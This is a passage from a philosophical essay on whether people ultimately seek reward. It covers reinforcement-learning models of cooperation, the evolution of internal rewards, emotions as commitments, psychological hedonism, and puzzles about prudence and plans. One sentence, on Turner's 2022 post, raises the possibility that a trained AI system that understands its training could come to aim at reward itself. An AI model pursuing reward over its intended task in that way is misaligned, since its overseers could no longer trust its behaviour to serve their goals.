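| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | cooperate | defect | cooperate | δ is above 1/3 |

Only win-stay, lose-shift reliably sustains cooperation. With this strategy, if one learner defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating. Under grim trigger, a single accident leads to a long spell of defection.

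Tit-for-tat is missing from the table. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. If δ is above 1/4, the player due to retaliate would earn more by forgiving, because both would then cooperate from that round on. A learner that meets this situation often enough will discover this and stop playing tit-for-tat.

Learners may not find a strategy even if it is stable. When Barfuss and Meylahn gave the learners perfect information and made them replace their old values completely at each update, at most 1.6 per cent of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. With learning and exploration rates both below 0.1 and δ at 0.99, the figure rose to between 40 and 50 per cent. It rose above 80 per cent when the learners relied on limited samples of actual play, which varied by chance. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that this random variation dislodges learners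 from the other two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. Exploration had to be moderate, since too much kept cooperation low and too little slowed learning.

More recent simulations also find that patience and slow learning favour cooperation. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) and *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), which both model learners with reputations, cooperation generally increased with the weight on future rewards and decreased with the learning rate. A fast learner that meets a few defectors early on may settle on defection before it has had time to benefit from cooperating. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report the same pattern for pairs and for larger groups. They add that short-sighted learners still cooperate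 moderately if they retain past experience, which the equilibrium calculation would not lead us to expect.

In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), the players' behaviour affects whether they stay in a prosperous environment. Learners that cared enough about the future could sustain cooperation without exploring, but might not regain it after a collapse. With a little exploration, only about half of the possible starting strategies led to cooperation.

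Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that a learner can treat other people as part of its environment while their strategies stay fixed, but not while everyone is learning at once. Each learner is then adjusting to a partner that is adjusting to it, so whether they cooperate can depend on how they learn as well as on their rewards. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners had very similar incentives throughout but ended up cooperating in anything from under 2 to over 80 per cent of cases, so the rewards alone were not enough to predict cooperation.

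The learners were also very slow. Barfuss and Meylahn's basic version needed about a million rounds, which would take a person about 2,700 years at one round a day. The version that learned from batches of rounds needed about a hundred thousand, or about 270 years. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes two learners that also came to cooperate, and remarks that such a prisoner would first spend many lifetimes in jail. People get to know a new colleague within weeks, so they must start with a good deal that these learners lacked.

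### Where rewards come from

People may inherit some of what they find rewarding. Natural selection favours fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an individual can expect to have. Individuals could not learn from fitness by trial and error, because the results arrive too late. An animal that inherits a liking for sugar does not need to learn which foods lead to more grandchildren.

In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto made this separation exact. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) credits them with defining the best reward function for a given measure of fitness. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this is the function that leads to the highest expected fitness, across the environments an agent might face, when the agent learns from it. The agent maximises reward during its lifetime, while selection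 works on the reward function over generations. Reward and fitness can differ, as when a taste for sugar that served our ancestors well harms people who can easily get sugar.

A further difficulty is that the benefit of a trusting disposition depends on how trustworthy other people are, which also evolves. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that when agents evolve together, their rewards have no clear end point to converge towards.

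*Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2017) models this process in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each individual inherits four internal rewards, one for each outcome of a round, and any of them may be negative. She learns only from these rewards, repeating acts that bring positive ones. Her material payoffs determine how many offspring she has, and the offspring inherit her internal rewards.

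Dridi and Akçay first compared a few fixed types. "Realistic" individuals have internal rewards with the same signs as their material payoffs. "Selfish" ones find it rewarding to defect, and "other-regarding" ones find it rewarding to cooperate, even when their partner exploits them. Realistic individuals could spread through a selfish population because they learned to defect against selfish partners but could cooperate with each other. Every other type could invade a population of other-regarding individuals, who survived only in mixtures that included realistic ones.

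Dridi and Akçay then let all four rewards evolve freely. Many successful individuals had a positive reward for mutual cooperation and a negative one for being exploited. Selfish individuals were successful too, and their type prevailed 15 to 20 per cent of the time. When partners stayed together for only 10 rounds instead of 150, selfishness became the most common type, because the conditional cooperators were too slow to learn to defect against selfish partners.

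On average, the internal reward that evolved was highest for mutual defection, which ranked only third in material payoff. In another version of the model, Dridi and Akçay let the internal reward depend on both players' payoffs. When the benefits of cooperation were large enough relative to its cost, a reward for joint success evolved. One-sided cooperation, in which only one player helped, became more frequent, but mutual cooperation did not.

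Other models make an agent's reward depend more directly on other agents. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), an agent's evolved internal reward can depend on how much reward others have recently received or expect to receive soon. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for every moment that another carrier of its genetic material stays alive, in proportion to how genetically similar the two are.

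All these agents maximise reward, but when they help, it is often because someone else's success is part of their reward. This is consistent with reward maximisation, but to reconcile it with psychological egoism, one would have to show that the agent wants the internal signal and values the other's success only as a means to it. The models don't distinguish between valuing the other's success as a means and valuing it for its own sake.

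Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects to extending the reward in this way. He argues that if we explain why people start risky businesses by adding a sense of "calling" or "personal fulfillment" to their reward, we can no longer identify what they are maximising. This is a good objection to additions made after the fact, but a weaker one to the work of Dridi and Akçay, who let selection on material payoffs determine the internal rewards and could then predict when selfishness would prevail.

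### Generosity towards people we will not meet again

None of this explains why the traveller tips a waiter she will never see again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) argues that such generosity is a by-product of selection for reciprocity. Our ancestors could never be sure they had met someone for the last time. Wrongly ruling out another meeting could lose them years of cooperation, whereas wrongly expecting one wasted only a single favour.

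Delton and his co-authors simulated 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Agents met in pairs, with half the pairs interacting for one round and half for several. Each agent got an imperfect clue about which kind of encounter it was in, and could either play tit-for-tat or defect throughout. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by one unit and raised its partner's by three. At the start, agents that judged an encounter to be a single round almost never cooperated.

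In one set of runs, agents were wrong 16 per cent of the time when they judged an encounter to be one-off. They still evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of these encounters when repeated interactions averaged five rounds, and in 96 per cent when the average was ten. With better clues, agents were wrong only 7 per cent of the time, but they still cooperated in 47 per cent of these encounters when repeated interactions averaged ten rounds.

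A reward maximiser can do better by cooperating even when an encounter will probably last only one round. For a rough calculation, suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, cooperating earns 20 units and defecting earns 3. In a single round, cooperating earns one unit less than defecting. If there is a 16 per cent chance of ten rounds and an 84 per cent chance of one, the expected gain from cooperating is 0.16 × 17, or about 2.7 units, and the expected loss is 0.84 units.

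In other runs, Delton and colleagues made agents always defect when they judged an encounter to be one-off, but let the strength of evidence they needed for that judgement evolve. The agents evolved to require such strong evidence that they cooperated in about 60 per cent of encounters that really were one-off. Selection can thus produce generosity by changing either an agent's beliefs or how it acts on them. If the traveller's generosity comes from how she acts on her beliefs, she may know that she will never return and still want to tip.

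Akdeniz and van Veelen object that an agent could avoid the problem by defecting in the first round and cooperating only if there is a second. Delton and colleagues' agents could not do this because they could only play tit-for-tat or defect throughout. Akdeniz and van Veelen also doubt that people confuse one-off with repeated encounters, since people in experiments distinguish quite accurately between high and low chances of another round. Finally, they argue that important favours may be so rare, even between people who meet every day, that reciprocity could not have evolved for them. The model shows that selection for reciprocity can produce one-off generosity, but it depends on a narrow choice of strategies and on assumptions about ancestral life that are hard to check.

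### Emotions as commitments

In the 1980s, the economist Robert Frank offered an explanation of cooperation that does not require repeated interaction. In the summary by Akdeniz and van Veelen, who defend the explanation, unselfish behaviour lowers fitness, but being committed to such behaviour can raise it because others then treat you differently.

Suppose Clara has €10. If she gives it to David, it becomes €30, and he can either return €15 or keep everything. If David cares only about money, he will keep everything, so Clara, knowing this, will keep her €10 and David will get nothing. If she can see that guilt would stop him from cheating her, she will hand over the money and he will end up with €15. Guilt makes him give up the other €15, but without it Clara would not have trusted him with the money.

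Anger can work in the same way. Suppose Clara offers David a share of €10, and neither gets anything if he refuses. If David cares only about money, he will accept one cent. If Clara knows that an insulting offer would make him angry enough to refuse, she will offer more. His anger gets him a larger share but creates no new wealth, and if he refuses, both lose. Akdeniz and van Veelen see it as an advantage of Frank's theory that it explains vengefulness as well as honesty. They add that humans do not seem to live in more closely related groups or interact repeatedly more often than other primates, so relatedness and repetition cannot easily explain why human morality is distinctive. But humans do depend more on plans and agreements in which one person has to act first.

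The theory works only if people can recognise commitment at least some of the time, because David would do best of all if he looked honest but kept the €30. More generally, Dridi and Akçay report that in earlier models, concern for others can be evolutionarily stable if players can observe each other's preferences, but otherwise selection favours preferences that match fitness exactly.

Glukhov claims that commitment cannot be reduced to reward maximisation, because it means knowingly doing what is not optimal. This is true if David's reward is money. But if guilt would be as bad for him as losing €20, keeping the €30 is worth only €10 to him, and returning €15 maximises his reward. Frank's theory would work equally well if David did not dread guilt and simply wanted to treat Clara fairly, because Clara needs to know only that he will return the money. The philosopher David Gauthier's constrained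 maximisers, by contrast, keep the same preferences and change how they choose.

### From possible learners to actual people

Barfuss and Meylahn's learners cooperated although each was rewarded only with its own points, so cooperation does not require concern for others. But a model cannot show that people cooperate for the same reason, because agents with quite different rewards can cooperate too. To find people's reasons, we need evidence about people, such as whether they still cooperate when nobody can reciprocate.

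Saving for old age is harder for trial-and-error models to explain. The 35-year-old worker will grow old only once, so he cannot try out several retirements. Glukhov similarly argues that people would have to repeat innovation or crime many times to learn how rewarding they are, and that where such repetition is impossible, people fall back on rules of thumb, norms and customs. Silver and colleagues leave room for inherited knowledge and for planning, and someone who can imagine being old and poor does not need to experience it first. But the worker's saving then depends on how well he foresees his old age and how much he cares about it, and a table of values learned from past rounds does not explain either.

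People also learn by imitating each other. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which imitation could account for about 62 per cent of strategic choices. They treat the remaining 38 per cent as a reason to study reinforcement learning, but the 62 per cent is a reason not to rely on reinforcement learning alone. A traveller who tips because the people at the next table did may never have compared the results of tipping with those of not tipping.

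## Philosophical arguments about whether people ultimately want reward

A traveller may tip because the people at the next table did, but she still wants something from it, perhaps to fit in, avoid a scene or do right by the waiter. The motivational claim is that if we keep asking why she wants that, we always arrive at some reward for her. In this section, "reward" means pleasure, including relief from pain.

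### Two claims about ultimate desires

Psychological hedonism is the view that each person ultimately desires only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, distinguishes two versions. Under intrinsic hedonism, a man who wants a new watch does want the watch, but only because he expects pleasure from it. Under reductive hedonism, what he calls a desire for the watch is a desire for the pleasure of owning it. Tilley considers the intrinsic version more plausible and more widely held. Below, "hedonism" refers to that version.

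Psychological egoism is broader than hedonism, because a person's own good may include more than pleasure. A woman who ultimately wants power, and would want it even if it made her miserable, is a counterexample to hedonism but not to egoism. A mother who ultimately wants her son to recover is a counterexample to both.

Neither view is about how people ought to behave, although Bentham also held that pain and pleasure determine what we should do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

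### The case for hedonism

Hedonism is simple in that it assumes only one kind of ultimate desire, but it needs extra beliefs to make up for the desires it leaves out. Nearly everyone accepts that people sometimes want pleasure for its own sake, and a hedonist uses that desire to explain why a thirsty man drinks, a worker saves and a traveller tips. To explain why a mother gives her son his medicine, a hedonist must also suppose she believes that his recovery will bring her pleasure or spare her pain. If she ultimately wants him to recover, she only has to believe that the medicine works. Hedonism's simplicity is a reason to prefer it only if it fits the evidence as well as its rivals do.

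Hedonists can also point to the satisfaction people take in helping. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected hedonism as an account of motives, but in *The Methods of Ethics* he grants that we share the pleasures and pains of people we love, and that kindly feeling is itself highly pleasant. He therefore finds it at least plausible that benevolent people seek these pleasures.

One might also argue that if a boy learned to share his sweets because his parents praised him for it, he still shares for the pleasure as an adult.

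### Pleasure as the cause of a desire and as its object

The argument from childhood confuses what caused a desire with what the desire is for. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore explains the difference with a glass of port. Suppose he wants one. The idea of drinking it gives him a little pleasure, which helps to cause his desire. But he already has that pleasure, and he wants the port, which he does not yet have. Pleasure would be the object of his desire only if he wanted the port for the enjoyment he expected from it. In either case he could truthfully say that he wants the port "because of the pleasure", and Moore thinks this ambiguity is the main reason people believe in psychological hedonism.

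Moore adds that he cannot want only the expected pleasure, because a desire for pleasure alone might lead him to drink bitter wormwood instead of port. This is a weak objection to intrinsic hedonism, because a hedonist can reply that Moore wants port as a means to pleasure, which he believes port will provide and wormwood will not.

The distinction also applies to causes in the distant past, such as the praise that taught the boy to share or the traveller to tip. Sidgwick says that benevolence can grow out of a purely egoistic impulse and still be a desire to do good to others for their sake. He argues that even if all our earliest desires had been for pleasure, this would have little bearing on what adults want. He also doubts that they were, because children seem to him to act more on impulse than adults and less from a conscious aim at pleasure. The boy's upbringing also does not show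 that he cares about his friends, because he may share only for the praise he has learned to expect.

Alex Turner drew the same distinction for artificial learning systems in a 2022 post, "Reward is not the optimization target". He argued that reward strengthens the processes that led to it, so a trained system need not aim at reward. The main objection is that a system that can understand its own training could come to aim at reward.

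People can desire a thing and also desire the pleasure it gives them. Sidgwick considers ordinary hunger a direct impulse to eat food. A gourmand also wants the pleasure of eating, and this second desire can lead him to do things that hunger alone would not, such as working up an appetite beforehand or eating slowly to make the meal last longer.

### Butler's stone

The most famous argument against hedonism comes from an eighteenth-century bishop. Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, observed that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, and explained this by our having an appetite for food and none for stones. With the intermediate step filled in, his argument is:

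1. Some things please us only because we already wanted them and then got them.
2. In these cases, the desire for the thing comes before the pleasure.
3. Therefore, we sometimes want things for themselves and not for the pleasure they bring.

The word "some" follows Tilley's reconstruction. Butler seems to have meant all pleasures. Sidgwick objects that many sights, sounds and smells please him even though he had not desired them beforehand.

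The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) argues that Butler's conclusion does not follow, because the premises concern what people want and hedonism concerns why they want it. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made the same reply in their 1998 book *Unto Others*, which the course handout *Altruism and hedonism* (2021) summarises.

Suppose a woman wants more pleasure in her life, and a friend tells her she would enjoy singing in a choir. She joins and comes to want to sing well. When she does, she is delighted, and she would not have been if she hadn't wanted to sing well. Butler's premise is true of her, because her desire to sing well came before her pleasure in doing so. But an expectation of pleasure produced that desire, as hedonism requires.

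Lord Kames, an eighteenth-century Scottish judge, gave a version of Butler's argument that would rule this out. He held that nobody can expect pleasure from a good deed unless they already want to do it. Tilley answers that we can expect pleasure from something we do not yet want if it resembles things we have enjoyed before, or if somebody we trust recommends it, as the friend of the woman in the choir did.

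Sober and Wilson are therefore right that Butler's argument does not refute hedonism. However, Tilley shows that Butler's premise undermines one of the main arguments for hedonism. Many people reason that because we usually feel pleased when we get what we want, pleasure must be what we were after. Suppose a man wants his neighbour's operation to succeed, and is pleased when it does. If Butler's premise is true of him, his pleasure comes from getting what he wanted, whatever made him want it. He would be just as pleased if he had wanted it purely for his neighbour's sake. Tilley does not defend the premise, but he finds it plausible, and it is hard to see why the man would be pleased if he had not cared how the operation went.

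Butler also objected to calling every desire self-love just because it belongs to the person who has it. If we talked that way, he argued, we would need new words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates his own advantage from someone who ruins himself for revenge or friendship. The revenge example shows that egoists have more than kindness to explain, since a man who bankrupts himself to destroy a rival seems to care as little about his own interest as one who does so to save a friend.

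### The paradox of hedonism

Sidgwick observed that a desire for pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too strong, and he called this "the fundamental paradox of Hedonism". The pleasures of study go mainly to people whose curiosity makes them forget themselves, and an artist who thought about her own enjoyment while painting would enjoy it less. He limited the paradox mainly to active enjoyments, because a glutton can aim at the pleasures of eating without spoiling them.

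If some enjoyments come only to people who want things other than pleasure, then people who experience them must want such things. Hedonism allows this, as long as people want those things as means to pleasure. To refute hedonism, the paradox of hedonism would have to show that some pleasures are available only to people who want something else for its own sake. That is doubtful as a general rule, since a commuter who wants her bus to come only so that she can get home is still pleased to see it.

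Sidgwick's best example is a competitive game. Before it starts, an ordinary player does not care about winning and only wants the excitement of the contest. Once she is playing, she starts to want to win, and the more she wants it, the more she enjoys the game. If she wanted to win only as a means to enjoyment, that desire should fade once she realised she would enjoy the afternoon more by letting her friend win. With some players it probably would, but others would still want to win. A hedonist can reply that those players expect to hate losing, so the example does not settle whether they want to win for its own sake.

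The paradox is also less severe in practice than it sounds. Sidgwick thinks the conflict between wanting pleasure and wanting other things is usually brief, and that people who aim at happiness do best by alternating between the two. Someone can take up gardening for enjoyment and then think only about the roses. A far-sighted hedonist would have good reason to acquire such desires. But if he came to want healthy roses for their own sake, hedonism would no longer be true of him.

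### The experience machine

We could test whether somebody ultimately wants only pleasure by offering them a great deal of pleasure without the things that usually produce it. In the 1970s, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could do this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts that the machine can provide any experience a person might desire, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and that the experience feels just like the real thing. In Nozick's 1989 version, people enter for life and forget that they did so. Other people can have machines too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

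Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. This requires them to infer what is good for people from what people prefer. Psychological hedonism is a claim about what people want, so a preference for reality counts against it more directly.

Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In an experiment in Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 students preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 per cent did so in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, which used a shorter description of the machine.

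Some people who refused the experience machine had not accepted the scenario as described. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's experiment gave reasons that contradicted the description, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Guido Löhr found that 39 per cent of laypeople who chose reality, and 46 per cent of philosophers who did, failed to imagine the scenario as described, either by contradicting it in this way or by adding features to it.

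A more serious objection is that people may refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. According to Weijers, only 3 of 24 chose reality when it would be worse than life in the machine. This result alone is weak evidence of bias, because a hedonist would also expect people to avoid a worse life.

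The more useful version made the two lives about equally pleasant and emphasised that the real one would be unfamiliar. Fifty-nine per cent preferred to stay in the machine, as did 71 per cent in Basil Smith's similar test of a more varied group. If contact with reality mattered most to them, they should have left. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also suggests risk aversion as a reason for refusing Nozick's offer. Smith criticised De Brigard's samples as too small and argued that relationships are affected differently in the reversed choice than in Nozick's. Some students may therefore have stayed to keep their friends rather than because they were biased.

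Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking students to judge for a stranger called Boris. In an early version, 45 of 93 students thought that Boris should connect to a machine. When Weijers changed the story so that neither life was the status quo, 75 of 124 did. He concludes that the results from his least biased scenario are not strong evidence for or against the view that well-being depends only on mental states. They are even less useful for testing psychological hedonism, because what a student recommends to Boris may not show what she wants for herself.

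Status quo bias weakens the case that people value reality, but refusing the experience machine still counts against psychological hedonism. A woman who gives up a lifetime of greater pleasure to keep the life she knows is not maximising her pleasure, whether she is attached to reality or only to what is familiar. A hedonist would have to add that she refuses in order to escape the distress she feels at the thought of leaving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a plausible explanation of some refusals, since people also put off going to the dentist to avoid a short period of discomfort. Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure determines how all our desires form, including the desire to stay out of the machine. But as Moore's glass of port shows, pleasure could cause our desires even if we often want something else.

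### Wills, life insurance and sacrifice

People often provide for events they will not live to see. A father pays €30 a month for insurance that will support his children if he dies young, though he can never enjoy watching them spend the money. Others give up their comfort, or even their lives, for posthumous fame. Sidgwick says they need not believe they will somehow enjoy it, because they may want the admiration of future generations more than their own pleasure.

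An egoist can count a lasting reputation as part of a person's own good, so a desire for posthumous fame is a problem only for hedonism. If the father ultimately wants his children to be secure after his death, egoism and hedonism are both false.

The hedonist replies that the father bought the policy for the satisfaction it gives him now. He sleeps better because he believes that his children will be safe, and he enjoys thinking of himself as a responsible parent. He probably does have these feelings, but that does not show that he bought the policy to get them. As with the neighbour's operation, he may be relieved because he already wanted his children to be safe. By Sober's reasoning, that desire could still be ultimate, or he could have it only for the sake of his own feelings.

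Suppose the insurer also offers a worthless policy for €15 a month, along with a pill that will make him believe he is fully covered. If he wants only his own pleasure, he should choose the worthless policy, because it gives him the same peace of mind and saves him €4,500 over twenty-five years. Most parents would probably refuse it.

A hedonist could say that the father refuses because he would feel terrible in the minute before the pill took effect. But then one minute of guilt would have to outweigh twenty-five years of extra spending money for a man who may be patient enough to pay into a pension every month. This is possible, since people can be patient about money and still avoid brief distress, but it requires the father to be very short-sighted in just this one case. Our guesses about what parents would do may also be unreliable, as some of the answers about Nozick's machine were.

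A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends has only a second or two to feel proud. A hedonist may say that the soldier is avoiding a lifetime of guilt, or expects a reward in heaven. A soldier who doesn't expect that reward would have to think that the rest of his life would contain more pain than pleasure if he let his friends die. Some soldiers may think so, but Sidgwick holds that a person can also believe that a sacrifice will leave him worse off and still decide to make it.

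### Hidden rewards

In each of these examples, the hedonist defended the theory by suggesting a reward that nobody could see. Sober and Wilson call these internal rewards. In *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, Brunero (2002) describes their view that social psychologists have been unable to prove that altruism exists because somebody can always invent an internal reward to explain what looks like altruism.

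People may also seek a reward without being aware of it. Sidgwick concedes that it would be hard to disprove that we unconsciously aim at pleasure, because getting what we want usually brings some pleasure. But he thinks the claim is equally hard to prove, because once we set aside what a person is conscious of wanting, we have no clear way to tell which consequence of an action was its aim. A hedonist can always invent an explanation, but that is no evidence that the explanation is true.

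Claims about particular internal rewards are easier to test. If the traveller tips only to avoid feeling guilty, she should be just as happy with an easier way to avoid the guilt. Sidgwick noticed that we can often escape the pain of seeing somebody suffer by thinking about something else. He says we are sometimes tempted to do this, and can tell the temptation apart from the wish to help. Batson's experiments tested a similar idea through behaviour instead of introspection, by letting some participants simply leave. If people help only to relieve their own distress, they should help less often when they can leave.

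Sober and Wilson preferred an evolutionary argument. Suppose one parent looks after a baby only for her own pleasure, while another ultimately wants the baby to be well. The first will neglect the baby whenever she stops believing that looking after it is the best way to get pleasure or avoid pain, but the second does not need that belief. Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection would probably have favoured parents with some direct concern for their children, because such parents are more reliable.

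This is a modest reason to doubt hedonism. Selection might have made a baby's crying so unpleasant that even parents who seek only their own comfort reliably care for the baby, much as it shaped the internal rewards in Dridi and Akçay's simulations. The argument is also in tension with Sober and Wilson's view that a hedonist can explain any helping behaviour. The more closely hedonistic parents can match the behaviour of loving ones, the less selection would favour love.

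Argument alone can show that the pleasure of helping and the training of children do not establish hedonism, but it cannot show that hedonism is false. Whether it is false depends on what people do when they can have the pleasure without the thing they say they want, or the thing without the pleasure. Even a clear counterexample would establish only that some people sometimes want something other than pleasure for its own sake, not how much everyday saving and helping people do for pleasure.

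## Philosophical arguments about prudence, plans, promises and groups

Wanting only pleasure does not explain why a worker pays into a pension, because he might want pleasure this month and not care about being poor at seventy. A reward theory must also assume that he cares about later rewards as well as present ones. In this section, "reward" means pleasure in Sidgwick's argument, points in the games, and utility everywhere else.

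### Whether maximisation explains prudence or assumes it

A 35-year-old worker with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 would give up about €215 today for €1,000 in thirty years. A colleague with a factor of 0.8 would give up only about €1.24. Both maximise the sum of their discounted rewards, but the first is far more willing to save because his discount factor is higher. The theory that people maximise reward takes this factor as given.

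Maximisation explains some of the worker's behaviour once we know his discount factor. We can predict how his saving will change if his wages rise, and the factor we estimate from his pension should also fit his decision about a car loan. But we still haven't explained why he gives his later self any weight.

Sidgwick saw that prudence needs explaining. People often ask why anyone should sacrifice their own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. He thought we could just as well ask an egoist why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. The question is hardest for followers of David Hume, who held that a person is only a connected series of feelings and that the permanent self is a fiction. If they are right, Sidgwick asked, why should one part of the series care more about another part than about any other series?

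Sidgwick did not press the question, because common sense sees no need for reasons to pursue one's own interest, and he counted the axiom of prudence as self-evident. A follower of Hume could give a fuller reply. At seventy, the worker will remember being thirty-five, live with the results of what he did then, and perhaps still be pursuing some of the same projects. He has no such links with a stranger. These links may well explain why most people care more about their own future than about other people's, but that explanation does not follow from the theory of maximisation and has to be added to it.

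### Nagel and Parfit on reasons across time

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that prudence does not have to start from a desire. Suppose a woman will move to Lisbon in March and will then have a reason to speak Portuguese. Nagel would say that she therefore has a reason to take lessons in January, whether or not she feels like it, because reasons are timeless. If she recognises this reason, that recognition will make her want the lessons. Somebody who ignored his future reasons would fail to see the present as one time among many, all equally real. Nagel argued for altruism in a similar way, from the fact that each of us is one person among others who are equally real.

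If Nagel is right, the worker desires a comfortable old age because he sees that he will have reason to want it. The motivational claim is then wrong, because that desire is not the starting point of his decision to save.

One reply to Nagel is that many people know they will grow old and still do not save. They seem to understand time but lack concern for their future, and a defender of the desire-based view can say that this concern is the desire Nagel left out. Changing values are another difficulty for Nagel. A socialist student may expect to be a conservative at fifty, but it is hard to believe that he should start donating to the conservatives now. Nagel's argument is more convincing for needs that a person accepts both now and later, such as heating in old age.

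In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued against the self-interest theory, the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever makes their own life as a whole go best. On this theory, a person should give equal weight to all times in their life, but not to all people. Parfit compared it with two rivals. According to the present-aim theory, a person has most reason to do what best achieves their current aims. According to impartial morality, they should give everyone's good equal weight.

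An egoist who refuses to help strangers may say that their good is not his. But a present-aim theorist can reply that the aims the egoist will have at seventy are not his now. If the egoist answers that a difference in time alone cannot matter, a moralist can say the same about a difference between people. Parfit also held that a person's identity over time consists largely of psychological connections, such as memories and lasting intentions. Since these weaken over the years, he thought it might not be irrational to care less about one's distant future.

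The egoist can reply that trade-offs between times differ from trade-offs between people. If the worker gives up a holiday, his own pension compensates him, but nobody compensates the traveller for her tip. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, also describe an argument by Christine Korsgaard that anyone who rationally pursues projects over time must put the whole person before the momentary self. These replies give the egoist some grounds for counting his own future but not other people's interests. They do not show that maximisation alone explains prudence while helping others needs a special explanation, because in the calculations for the worker and the traveller, both the discount factor and the weight *w* on a partner's points had to come from outside the theory.

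### The toxin puzzle

A person who gives full weight to her future can still do badly if she decides on each act separately when the time comes. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers a person a million dollars for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect the intention, and the money will be in the bank by ten in the morning. The person does not have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

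Suppose a woman is offered a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She would gladly be ill for a day for that much money. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill, so she will not drink it if she maximises reward act by act. She knows this at midnight, so she cannot intend to drink it, and she gets nothing. She also cannot plan to form the intention and drop it in the morning, because someone who plans to change her mind does not have the intention.

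She could form the intention by giving herself a separate reason to drink, for example by hiring a hitman to kill her if she didn't, but the contract forbids such arrangements. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control, because they are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. The woman has a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. She cannot form the intention just by wanting to have it, just as people cannot form a belief just by wanting to have it.

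Few people are paid for an intention alone, but promises can create the same problem. Suppose Eva and Jonas both have roofs to repair, and a helper gives up one day but saves the owner three. Jonas offers to help Eva on Saturday if she will help him on Sunday. Eva moves abroad for good on Monday. By Sunday her own roof will be finished, so she would lose a day by helping Jonas and gain nothing. If Jonas, like the brain scanner, can tell that she makes decisions in this way, he will not come on Saturday. Promising will not help her if she would break the promise for the same reason. If she were staying, the prospect of further favours could solve the problem.

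### Resolute choice and the point of having plans

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can carry out a plan because she adopted it. Suppose that in December the worker values saving his January bonus at 10 and spending it at 6. He knows he will prefer to spend it once it arrives. If he ignores this, he will plan to save but then spend, which he values in December at 6. If he takes it into account, he may pay for a locked account, which costs him 1 and leaves him with 9. McClennen called this sophisticated choice. A resolute chooser sticks to his plan, saves without the lock and gets 10. By the same reasoning, a resolute Eva gets her roof repaired, and a resolute woman drinks the toxin and becomes a millionaire.

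The usual objection is that resolute choice is irrational when the time comes to act. In January the worker prefers to spend, and what he preferred in December is in the past. If he saves anyway, he chooses what he now considers worse. If the plan has made him prefer saving, he is an ordinary maximiser again. McClennen thought that people could come to prefer an act because it belongs to a plan worth adopting. This answers the charge of irrationality, but it turns resolute choice into a claim about how preferences change, and the preferences of somebody who would gain by dropping the plan may not have changed.

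Michael Bratman gave a more modest defence of plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that people need plans because they have little time to think and must coordinate with others and with themselves over time. Once a woman has decided to travel on Friday, she can book a hotel, tell her sister when to expect her and stop comparing trains. She gets these benefits only if she does not keep reopening the question. A maximiser can accept all of this, because reconsidering takes effort and a habit of keeping to plans may bring more reward on average. The hard case is when reconsidering takes no effort and the person can see that she would now prefer to drop the plan.

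For such cases, Bratman later proposed asking whether the person would afterwards be glad to have kept to the plan and would regret having abandoned it. The worker would probably regret spending his bonus, so he has a reason to save it. The woman who has already been paid would not regret pouring the toxin away, so she has no reason to drink it. This agrees with what most people would say about both cases, but it does not solve Eva's problem. Once abroad, she may be quite pleased to have had Sunday off, unless she cares about Jonas or about keeping her word.

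The worker's later regret also gives him a reason in January only if he already cares how he will feel later, which raises Sidgwick's question again. The psychiatrist George Ainslie's explanation is closer to reward maximisation, since in it the worker saves because he treats this January's choice as a precedent for many later ones.

### Constrained maximisation

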